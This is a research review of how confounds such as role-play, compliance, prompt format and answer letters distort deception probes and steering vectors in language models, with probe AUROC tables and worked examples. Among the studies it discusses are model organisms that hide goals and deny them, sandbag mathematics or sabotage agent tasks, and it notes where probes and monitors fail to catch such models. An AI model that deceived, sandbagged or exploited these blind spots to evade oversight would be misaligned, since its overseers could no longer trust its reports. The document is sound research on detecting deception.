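The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. I describe each probe by its training data.

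| Training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood reversed | Persona belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
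| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
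| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes rank the answers backwards on the compliance test. The wrong brackets affect their scores more than the wrong sum does. The exception is the probe built from "Are you being deceptive?". It ranks answers backwards on two other tests, so its 0.956 on the compliance test probably means only that its direction is inverted.

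A regression can't separate truth from compliance in that dataset, because every true answer breaks the rule and every false one follows it. The missing examples, [13] and (11) under the same instruction, would be easy to add. With all four kinds of example, a regression of the score on truth and compliance would estimate the size of each effect instead of only showing which is larger.

### An adjusted estimate from the published results

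The persona experiment contains all the necessary examples. Under the persona prompt, the true answer is unlikely and goes against the prompt. In a control experiment, von Klinski and colleagues put the same two answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, where the true answer is likely and follows the prompt. Every answer therefore appears under both prompts, so truth is uncorrelated with the prompt and with likelihood and obedience, which reverse when the prompt changes.

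Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a truth effect and a combined effect of everything that reverses with the prompt. Under the assistant prompt, the gap between true and false answers is then the truth effect plus the combined effect, and under the persona prompt it is the truth effect minus the combined effect. The average of the two gaps is the truth effect, and half their difference is the combined effect. A regression on the individual scores would give the same result.

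The paper reports AUROCs instead of gaps. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, however, the gap in standard deviations is √2 times the normal quantile of the AUROC. This gives rough estimates for seven of the probes:

| Training data | AUROC, persona prompt | AUROC, assistant prompt | Truth effect | Combined nuisance effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 0.976 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
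| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.824 | 0.602 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.819 | 0.893 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.991 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| True and false answers in the same context | 0.901 | 0.986 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| New probe | 0.976 | 0.978 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

The "Did you lie?" probe responds to truth almost as strongly as the role-play probe does. It ranks answers backwards under the persona prompt because it responds even more strongly to the properties that reverse. Its AUROC of 0.328 therefore doesn't show that it lacks a truth signal. These estimates are approximate because the published AUROCs are averages over 15 personas and the spread of scores may differ between the two prompts.

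The results also vary between models. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three reversed datasets but only 0.171 under the persona prompt. So likelihood, persona belief and compliance, at least as these datasets measure them, can't explain that failure, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds remain. The probe trained on true and false answers in the same context failed the compliance test on Llama, with a score of 0.032, but scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B.

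That probe was also the most consistent of the earlier ones under the persona prompt, with AUROCs of 0.901, 0.934 and 0.955 on the three models. This may be because the system prompt in its training data doesn't reveal the label. But its training set is also by far the largest, at 129,776 responses, so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains the consistency.

Someone who doesn't count role-play as deception could excuse the failures under the persona prompt, but not those on the compliance test, which doesn't use a persona.

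### A probe trained on disobedient truths

The new probe in the tables is an ordinary logistic regression. Von Klinski and colleagues changed the training data instead of adjusting the fit. A third of the examples are true and false statements, a third are negated versions of such statements, and a third are yes-or-no questions with a system prompt that demands the wrong answer. Each question appears with both answers, labeled by truth, so the answer labeled true disobeys the prompt. The models give the false answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

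In the first two thirds of the questions, the prompt asks for a fact, so true statements comply and false ones don't. In the last third, false statements comply and true ones don't. The correlation between truth and compliance is therefore about 1/3, but it would be 1 without the last third. Including these questions creates the overlap that partialling out needs. The logistic regression can use this overlap directly, because compliance no longer predicts the label as well as truth does.

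The improvement on role-play also comes partly from reading the activation at a different token. The original truth probe, without a chat format, scored 0.607 under the persona prompt. Reading the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised this to 0.898. Using a chat format left it about the same, at 0.885. Adding the disobedient truths raised it to 0.975, even without the extra topic that the full probe includes. The disobedient truths had a much larger effect on the compliance test, where they raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000.

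The paper acknowledges that the perfect scores on the reversed datasets are unsurprising, because the training data target the same confounds. The persona results are better evidence, since training included no such characters. Under the persona prompt, the probe's average AUROC was 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. The probe did worst on fictional worlds, with an AUROC of 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. This may be because the models have learned so much about these worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one.

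### False alarms and the argument from intent

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the role-play probe and the instruction probe, on text that resembles deception but isn't meant to fool anyone. When the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only", or recited a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal, both probes flagged 87 to 100% of its responses as deceptive. When it translated or paraphrased a lie, they flagged fewer than 36%. When it spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of responses and the instruction probe only 4%.

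The probes flagged translated lies less often, which suggests that false content alone doesn't trigger them. But the translated and paraphrased lies often come with an explanation of the task, and averaging the score over the whole response dilutes the lie's effect. The probes also flagged fewer than 36% of responses given in the role of a visiting alien, but the paper's example of these correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of the low rate may reflect true answers.

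These test sets contain no deceptive examples, so they can't show whether real lies would score even higher. But the recited lines come from the original role-play data, so each sentence appears both as a lie and as an actor's line. Comparing each sentence's two scores would hold the words fixed and estimate the effect of the setting, including any intent to deceive. Gupta and colleagues could have computed this from their data, but they report only the false-alarm rate.

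*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues that probes trained on pairs of instructions detect intent. The content can't distinguish the classes, because the same true statements follow both instructions and the probe ignores the last five tokens. For example, the probe's input ends at "The blue whale is the", before "largest" or "smallest". The choice of facts explained only 2.5% of the variance in probe performance, far less than the choice of instructions. A repeat on Llama 3.3 70B gave 4.5% for the facts and 71.0% for the instructions.

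This rules out content as the explanation, but a probe that only detects the instruction would show the same pattern. The shares of variance also depend on how much each factor varied. The instructions ranged from white lies to forgery, while the datasets all contained simple factual material.

Matching probes to types of deception provides better evidence for the argument. The researchers trained 16 probes, each on a different type, and generated new test data for each type. The matching probe was among the best three for 8 of the 16 types, while chance would give 3. But the researchers generated these data with differently worded instructions to deceive. The result suggests that the probes respond to the meaning of an instruction and not just its wording, but it doesn't show whether they detect the intent to deceive or only the instruction to do so.

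The study also describes a false alarm that fits the compliance explanation. A system prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson and tells it to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When the model truthfully admits that Boeing knew about a software problem, the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies does not. The study suggests that the standard probe may flag a true answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

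Seven of the study's instruction pairs concern behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking and role-play. A researcher could add these to the training data to partial role-play out of the direction. Separating intent from instruction requires honest and deceptive answers to the same instruction. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues collected such answers in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) to test whether models report low belief in their own deceptive answers. When Qwen3-32B was given a neutral instruction, a language-model monitor judged 47% of its answers deceptive on the DeceptionBench benchmark and 27% on the MASK benchmark.

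If all the training examples shared one instruction, a probe couldn't use the instruction's wording to tell the classes apart, although the scenarios would still differ in how much pressure they apply. The labels also need checking, because Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of DeceptionBench's 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out the information the model was supposed to hide.

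### Separation that survives some controls

*Rift* controls for prompt length, but it tests a statistic rather than a trained probe. The statistic is the share of variation in the activations that falls outside their eight strongest directions. It averaged 0.160 for honest prompts, 0.179 for honest prompts padded to the length of the lies, and 0.238 for the lies. The lie scored higher for all 20 facts, but with so few facts, the true rate could be as low as 86%.

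The padding repeats the word "Note:", which probably adds less variety than a role-play instruction of the same length. Since the statistic measures variety, matching the number of tokens may correct for only part of the effect of length. A regression on length using both the padded and unpadded honest prompts would have the same problem. A varied but irrelevant story would make better padding.

A bluffing game in the same study comes closer to holding the format fixed. The model had to either invent a lie and make the user believe it, or help a teammate with the truth. The prompts were nearly equal in length. The statistic was higher for every lie, across 24 facts with Qwen2.5-7B and 11 with Phi-3-mini. But the instruction still revealed the label. A separate linear probe in the study transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but all its lying prompts used the same role-play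 template. *Rift* acknowledges that this could explain the transfer.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a probe can detect more than surface features. In much of their training data, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and then "Yes" or "No". The final reply is false when "Yes" follows a deceptive answer or "No" follows an honest one. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts the label by itself.

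When researchers use the probe, they often add a question with two possible replies to the transcript and subtract one reply's score from the other's. This cancels anything that shifts both scores equally, such as the length or topic of the conversation, and has the same effect as giving each transcript its own constant in a regression. It doesn't cancel differences between the two replies, such as which one the model assigns a higher probability.

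Their best probes detected hidden sabotage by AI agents in a test called SHADE-Arena with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The harmless examples included steps that agents took before starting the sabotage, so a secret instruction in the prompt doesn't fully determine the label. But sabotage steps come later in an episode. A regression could adjust for a step's position within the sabotage episodes, which contain both kinds of step, but not within honest episodes, which contain no sabotage.

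In another test, two models trained to have different hidden goals both deny having the same goal in identical words, so the denial is a lie from one model and true from the other. A probe trained on the general dataset separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. The text can't explain this result, but other differences between the models could. The researchers also held the model fixed and compared its denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. If several models answer questions about the same goals, a regression could adjust for both model and goal, leaving only the effect of whether the goal is the model's own.

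One of the eight models combines these controls. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. At a threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the same kind of denials to free users. Each rate is measured against the same model's denials of other goals, so a general effect of customer type can't explain the difference. The authors suggest that the model's persona for free users doesn't believe it has the goal.

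The probes were not clearly better than asking the model directly. Across the eight models, comparing the model's probabilities of admitting and denying that it lied gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe may therefore use much of the same information as the model's own answer.

The probe's AUROC was 0.63 on the model trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has that goal when asked, in which case its denial isn't a lie. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The example may have made the model aware of its goal, but it also supplied the kind of textual evidence whose absence had reduced sandbagging detection to 0.51 in the earlier study. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by inserting the same example into conversations with a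 model that doesn't have the goal. If the probe also flagged that model's true denials, it would be responding to the example rather than to a lie.

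## How much nuisance signal do steering vectors carry, and does removing it help?

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a confound to training data to measure how much it damages a steering vector. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the training instructions into five topics. They then built two training sets of the same size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its instructions from a single topic. Each steering vector was the target concept's mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' mean activations. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them pulls it down.

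| Steering vector | Training data | Score | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Natural mix | 0.565 | not reported |
| Unadjusted | 90% one topic | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Known topic direction projected off | 90% one topic | 0.583 | 0 |
| Their method, without topic labels | 90% one topic | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skewed mix cut the unadjusted vector's score by 46%. The vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. Steering harder doesn't fix this, because it adds more of the topic along with more of the concept. Projecting out the topic direction reversed the drop in score completely. This suggests that the projection removed little of value, though in principle it could have removed part of the concept too. Xenos and colleagues did not test partialling out, though the remaining examples from other topics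 should have made that possible.

Random errors in the training data do much less harm than a systematic skew. If a random 10% of the examples in each group are mislabeled, the two group averages move toward each other, and the difference in means shrinks by 20% without changing direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that random corruption shortened steering vectors but barely changed their direction. A researcher can correct for the shortening by increasing the steering strength.

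### Removing a confound without labels for it

The method that Xenos and colleagues propose needs labels for the concepts but not for the topics. It relies on the fact that topics vary within the other concepts' examples too, while the target concept does not. For each concept c, the method computes a scatter matrix S_c, which is the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over that concept's examples, where m is the average of the concepts' means. For the target concept t, it then computes

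A = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts).

A direction ranks high under A if the target's examples lie far from m along it and the other concepts' examples do not. The method keeps the k highest-ranking directions, which are the leading eigenvectors of A, and projects the steering vector onto them. The number r sets the penalty for variation that the other concepts share.

The running example shows what r does. Suppose the dataset also covers many other concepts, none of which involves deception, and half of each one's examples are role-play. The unadjusted deception vector is then a + 0.4b. If the method keeps a single direction, and we leave out the directions specific to the other concepts, the result is:

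| Penalty r | Direction | Cosine with a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 0.96 |
| 2.3 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 |
| Very large | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.80 |

A small penalty leaves role-play in the vector, and a very large one has the same effect as projecting role-play off. A value in between recovers a, but the data don't determine which one. Xenos and colleagues chose r and k for each concept by testing which settings steered best.

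The method also needs more than two groups. With only the deceptive and honest groups from the running example, both scatter matrices are the same, so comparing them can't distinguish deception from role-play. This fits the paper's results, in which adding five to ten other concepts to a single concept-free group clearly improved steering.

On the full benchmark, without a planted confound, the method beat the ordinary difference in means by 0.36 to 0.47 points on three models. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better still. The gain may come partly from removing naturally occurring confounds, and partly from removing noise or choosing r and k separately for each concept. Choosing them separately can't explain the whole gain, since one fixed setting of r and k still beat the other steering methods in 10 of 12 comparisons.

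### Vectors that encode an answer

Many steering experiments use questions with a fixed set of answers, so a vector can pick up a preference for one answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, call one version of this problem the label-outcome confound. They asked Llama-3.2-1B whether a second statement followed from a first or contradicted it, and the model almost always answered "entailment". It was right on nearly every item where the second statement followed and wrong on all 4,957 contradictions.

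Here, every item the model gets right is an entailment and every item it gets wrong is a contradiction. A vector that contrasts the two groups is meant to represent correct reasoning, but it could represent item type instead. Regression can't separate the two, because success and item type are perfectly correlated.

When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector only to contradictions, accuracy rose from 0 to 100%. In their cross-rule transfer test, they applied it to logical rules that the model already handled well. Accuracy on 500 entailment items fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model misclassified 298 of them as contradictions. A vector that repaired the model's reasoning would not have changed its correct answers.

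Two other tests support the conclusion that the vector pushes the model toward the word "contradiction". Adding a constant to the model's score for that word gave the same accuracy as the vector on the original task and three other reasoning benchmarks. The vector also corrected every contradiction when applied only at the token where the model states its answer, but none when applied only while the model wrote out its reasoning.

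It is less clear how the vector came to encode an answer, since the model gave the same answer in both groups. Contradictions may make the word "contradiction" slightly more likely, but not enough to change the model's answer.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated the effect of an answer's letter on steering from the effect of its meaning. Their questions ask whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. When they computed the vectors, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, so a vector toward "expected" was also a vector toward "C". They then tested the same vectors with every assignment of meanings to letters. The table shows how far steering shifted the model's preference between two answers, in log-probability, averaged over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

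| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Each meaning appears with each letter equally often, so the column averages separate the effects of letter and meaning if those effects are additive. The average shift is 3.6 for the letter and 1.0 for the meaning. Their sum of 4.6 almost exactly matches the shift under the original assignment, which supports that assumption. By this estimate, about 78% of the apparent success came from the letter.

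The share of nuisance signal varies between models and tasks. In a larger version of the test that also varied the symbols and option order, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter. On a dataset of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning in every reassignment. Tan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that some of the measured success of steering vectors came from spurious biases toward particular answers.

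The letter effect arose because Gao and colleagues read the activations just before the answer, after the model had seen the lettered options. When they read them at the end of the scenario instead, before the options appeared, the effect fell by 98%.

Removing letters doesn't remove every preference among answers, because models also tend to give correct answers a higher probability to begin with. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations between correct and wrong answers and added the resulting vector to Gemma-3-4B. The vector pushed the model towards whichever answer it already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

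They also computed one vector from questions where the model preferred the correct answer and another from questions where it preferred a wrong one. Both vectors were computed as correct minus wrong answers, but they pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional plot. If a stands for correctness and b for higher probability, the two vectors are roughly a + b and a − b, which are nearly opposite only if b is much larger than a. The plot may exaggerate the opposition, because it shows only the two dimensions along which the differences vary most and could leave out a correctness component common to both vectors. Averaging the two vectors would cancel b and show how large a is.

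### Does a cleaner direction steer better?

Whether removing a nuisance component helps depends on how the later layers respond to it. Suppose that adding a vector v changes the model's tendency to lie by u · v, where u describes that response. In the running example, the adjusted direction a and the difference in means, both scaled to length 1, then have these effects:

| What role-play does to lying | u | Effect of a | Effect of the difference in means |
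|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.43 |
| Encourages it | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.38 |
| Discourages it | (1, −2) | 1 | −0.26 |

If role-play has no effect on lying, the role-play component takes up part of the vector's length without contributing to steering, much as the topic component did in the planted experiment. If role-play encourages lying, removing the component weakens the steering effect, even though it makes the vector a better representation of deception. If role-play discourages lying strongly enough, the uncorrected vector steers in the wrong direction.

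Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, found that one component of a steering vector worked against the rest. They computed the vector as the difference in mean activations between unsafe and safe responses, but adding it mostly failed to make two models more willing to comply with harmful requests. To find out why, they paired each unsafe activation with a similar safe one and took the differences. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of components, to describe each difference as a sum of a few of them.

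Some of the components made the models refuse or warn that a request was illegal. Projecting one of these components out of the original vector increased compliance when the researchers steered halfway through the network, but had little or no effect at a later layer. When there were several refusal components, they picked the one whose removal worked best on a separate set of prompts. The result shows that the original vector contained a refusal component, but they identified it by its effect on behaviour, not by measuring a nuisance variable in the data.

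Hiramatsu and colleagues also checked whether each component had a consistent effect. For 128 instructions, they used a language model to identify the main concept that steering had added to the response. In seven of eight comparisons, these concepts were more alike when steering with individual components than with the difference in means. Part of this improvement came from discarding components without a clear or distinct meaning, since the same selection also helped when applied to randomly chosen differences.

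A component that seems incidental can also produce much of the steering effect. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes steering vectors computed from the text of the model's answers and projects out a direction found just before the answer begins. This consistently weakened steering. A researcher who assumed that this direction reflected only a difference in position would have removed a useful part of the vector.

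Gao and colleagues found that a small component of the steering vectors produced nearly all of the letter effect. They split each vector into the part along the directions that most affected the model's choice of letter, and the rest. The first part had 15.4% of the squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect, while the rest produced only 1.0%. The rest has a cosine of 0.92 with the original vector, so two vectors can be very similar and steer very differently. Removing the letter component eliminated a false sign of success but did not make the models follow the meaning any more closely.

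Removing a component can also reduce side effects. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) splits steering vectors to limit how much they disturb the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use. The part it keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21% of its loss in general performance. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) projects the refusal direction off vectors meant for other behaviours, because those vectors also changed how easily users could bypass a model's safety training. In models with more than 3 billion parameters, this typically reduced the side effect by only 15 to 25%.

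Two vectors may steer equally well even if one carries more nuisance signal. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B and computed vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors from different prompt types pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, so the choice of behaviour mattered more than the nuisance signal specific to each prompt type. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions.

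### Does a direction that detects deception also cause it?

Partialling out can't answer this question, because it uses only the labels, the nuisance variables and the activations at one layer, and the effect of steering depends on the layers after it. Two models that are identical up to that layer would have the same adjusted direction a, even if only one of them used it later.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* compares detection with steering in Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt describes a scenario and states a fact that the user then asks about. In the instructed version, the prompt tells the model to be honest, to invent something false, or to leave out the truth. In the spontaneous version, the prompt only gives the model a reason to deceive, and a language model labels the responses.

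Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better. They had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best instructed probe reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception. For steering on fabrication, the instructed direction was better. The table gives the average fabrication score, from 0 to 100:

| Prompts and intervention | Before steering | With the instructed direction | With the spontaneous direction |
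|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to deceive, direction added | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Told to be honest, direction added | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Told to fabricate, direction subtracted | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |

The omission results were more mixed. On prompts that gave a reason to deceive, adding the spontaneous direction raised the omission score from 49.7 to 87.8, and adding the instructed one raised it to 75.5.

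The study suggests that instructed deception may be more explicit in the activations and so give a more powerful direction. The result could also reflect a confound, because the steering directions come from the last token of the prompt, when the model has read its instructions but not yet written anything. Adding the instructed direction could work like an instruction to fabricate, which would produce lies without showing how the model represents deception when nobody asks for it. The instruction can't be partialled out of the instructed data because it also determines the label.

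The last prompt token gave the best steering directions but was a poor place to detect spontaneous deception, with an AUROC of 0.604. At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous fabrication directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 when computed from the responses, but 0.05 when computed from the last prompt token. If the same holds at layers 19 to 32, where the steering took place, two nearly perpendicular directions both caused fabrication.

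Other studies found directions that detect well but fail to steer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) used the difference in means to separate questions about real things from questions about invented ones, which a model should decline to answer. The direction separated them with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model decline less often and fabricate more. The paper attributes this to differences in how the prompts were structured, a kind of confound that partialling out might remove.

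A failure to steer is weaker evidence than a success, because the test may have been too hard. *Rift* reports that a direction that detected lies with an AUROC of 0.93 never made a small Qwen model lie in eight attempts at each layer and strength. A success required one particular false answer, and with only eight attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 31%. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along hallucination probes corrected 0% of errors across several models, but steering can't make a model give a right answer it doesn't know. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, the model never told a rival the truth before steering, so the test could have detected an increase in truthful answers but not a decrease.

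In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a truth probe mattered for behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

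Removing features near the top of both rankings changed 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On statements not used to rank the features, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, so the gap between the first two groups was smaller. Some gap is expected, because the first group was selected partly for its influence on the answer.

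In a better test of the probe, Tiwari and colleagues selected features without using any information about the model's answers. They chose the features that contributed most to the probe's scores, accounting for how active each feature was. Removing 16 of these changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's weights. The probe's scores therefore did depend on features that influenced the answers, but selecting features by its weights alone didn't find them. A feature with a large weight can contribute little because it is seldom active.

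These changes did not make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues conclude that this removed evidence of truth, which made "False" more likely. Removing a preference for the word "True" would have the same effect. Reassigning the answer words, as Gao and colleagues did with letters, could distinguish the two explanations.

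### What random directions and ablation add

Any large enough change to a model's activations can alter its behaviour, so researchers compare steering vectors with random directions of the same length. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, subtracting the instructed direction turned 96.6% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, and subtracting the spontaneous direction turned 86.2%. Random directions did so 35% of the time. An arbitrary direction would therefore have produced more than a third of the apparent success.

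The number of random directions also limits how low the p-value can go. That study used as few as six, and a steering vector that beats all six has a p-value of 1/7, or about 0.14. With the 20 used in the reasoning-mode study, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to features, steering with many random groups of the same size as the group under test and calculating significance from the spread of their effects.

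A random direction can't control for a confound, however. In a space of 4,096 coordinates, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 0.016, so it contains almost no role-play. A vector made entirely of role-play could easily have a larger effect than a random one. In the example where role-play encourages lying, adding b scaled to length 1 has an effect of 1.4, more than the effect of a. A better control for role-play is to add b at the same length and measure both lying and role-play in the output.

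In Yuan and Vlachos's controls, random vectors had no effect on the model's answers, but a vector computed from shuffled success and failure labels still changed every answer to "contradiction". They attribute this to the confound between success and item type, but shuffling should give both groups about the same mix of items, so the confound alone doesn't explain it. The difference between two shuffled groups is short and tends to point along the directions in which the activations vary most, and scaling it to a fixed length makes it as strong as a real steering vector. Random vectors drawn the same way for every coordinate rarely point along those directions. For one test, Gao and colleagues therefore used random vectors with the same covariance as the activations.

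Changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector doesn't show that the model normally relies on that vector. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) steered language models that grade other models' answers along a direction associated with bias. This changed the grades at least ten times as much as steering along random directions did. The paper concludes that the direction is sufficient to change the grades, but doesn't claim that the bias normally works through it.

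Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction as the model runs, to test whether the behaviour depends on that direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies when models abandon correct answers, does this at every layer so that no later layer can restore the component. As a control, it also ablates a direction that had failed earlier validation tests. A change in behaviour there would mean that the procedure disturbs the model generally. Because ablation can change the model's first answer, the paper compares only questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without ablation.

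Ablating a contaminated direction also removes the confound. Suppose the later layers respond only to the second coordinate, so *u* = (0, 1) and deception itself has no effect on lying. A role-play prompt raises the tendency to lie by 1.6. Ablating the difference in means reduces the increase to 0.57, which looks like evidence that the "deception direction" drives lying. Ablating *a* instead leaves the increase at 1.6.

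*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers specify the quantity they want to estimate and the interventions their claim covers. Partialling role-play out of a deception direction provides separate vectors for deception and role-play. Researchers can then add or ablate each vector to see which changes the model's behaviour.

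## Is it better to balance the data than to adjust afterwards?

Researchers who study language models can often balance their data because they generate their own examples, whereas economists can rarely assign the things they study, such as schooling or smoking. A researcher studying deception can write honest and deceptive answers for every persona, length and format, so that none of these properties correlates with the label. There is then no need to adjust for them afterwards with a nuisance model, which could be wrong. But this works only for deception that a researcher can produce on request.

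### Crossing deception with the nuisance variables

A factorial design includes every combination of its variables. In the running example, a balanced design would have 25 examples of each of the four kinds, instead of 45, 5, 5 and 45. The average activations, without noise, are:

| | Role-play | No role-play | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | (2.2, 1.6) | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Honest | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

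The difference in means between the rows is (1, 0), which is a. The difference between the columns is (1.2, 1.6), which is b. With balancing, 100 examples also estimate a as precisely as about 280 in the original proportions.

*The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) proves the general result for any number of two-valued variables. If each variable is coded as −1 or +1 and every combination has the same number of examples, any two variables are uncorrelated because they agree as often as they disagree. The regression coefficient for deception is then half the difference in means, no matter which other variables the regression includes. It is half because −1 and +1 are two units apart.

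The number of combinations doubles with each variable, from 16 for four variables to 1,024 for ten. A fractional design uses only some of them. With deception, persona, length and format each coded +1 or −1, a researcher could keep the eight combinations whose codes multiply to +1. Every pair of variables is still balanced, but the code for deception always equals the product of the other three. The estimated effect of deception therefore includes the three-way interaction among persona, length and format, which is usually small. If a researcher can cross only one variable with deception, the system prompt is a good choice, because *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that it explained most of the variation in probe performance.

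Balancing the data makes the difference in means a good steering vector, but a detector may still respond to role-play because a and b overlap. With noise of 0.5 per coordinate, the score of a least-squares probe trained on the balanced data rises by 0.42 with deception and 0.14 with role-play. When the probe was trained on the original data, the increases were 0.33 and 0.50.

### A two-by-two test

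Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers often study it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, but benchmark questions also have a rigid format, such as multiple choice. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the two properties by rewriting chat messages as benchmark questions and adding conversational prompts from a test dataset. The table shows the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation:

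| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Chat messages | Chat messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

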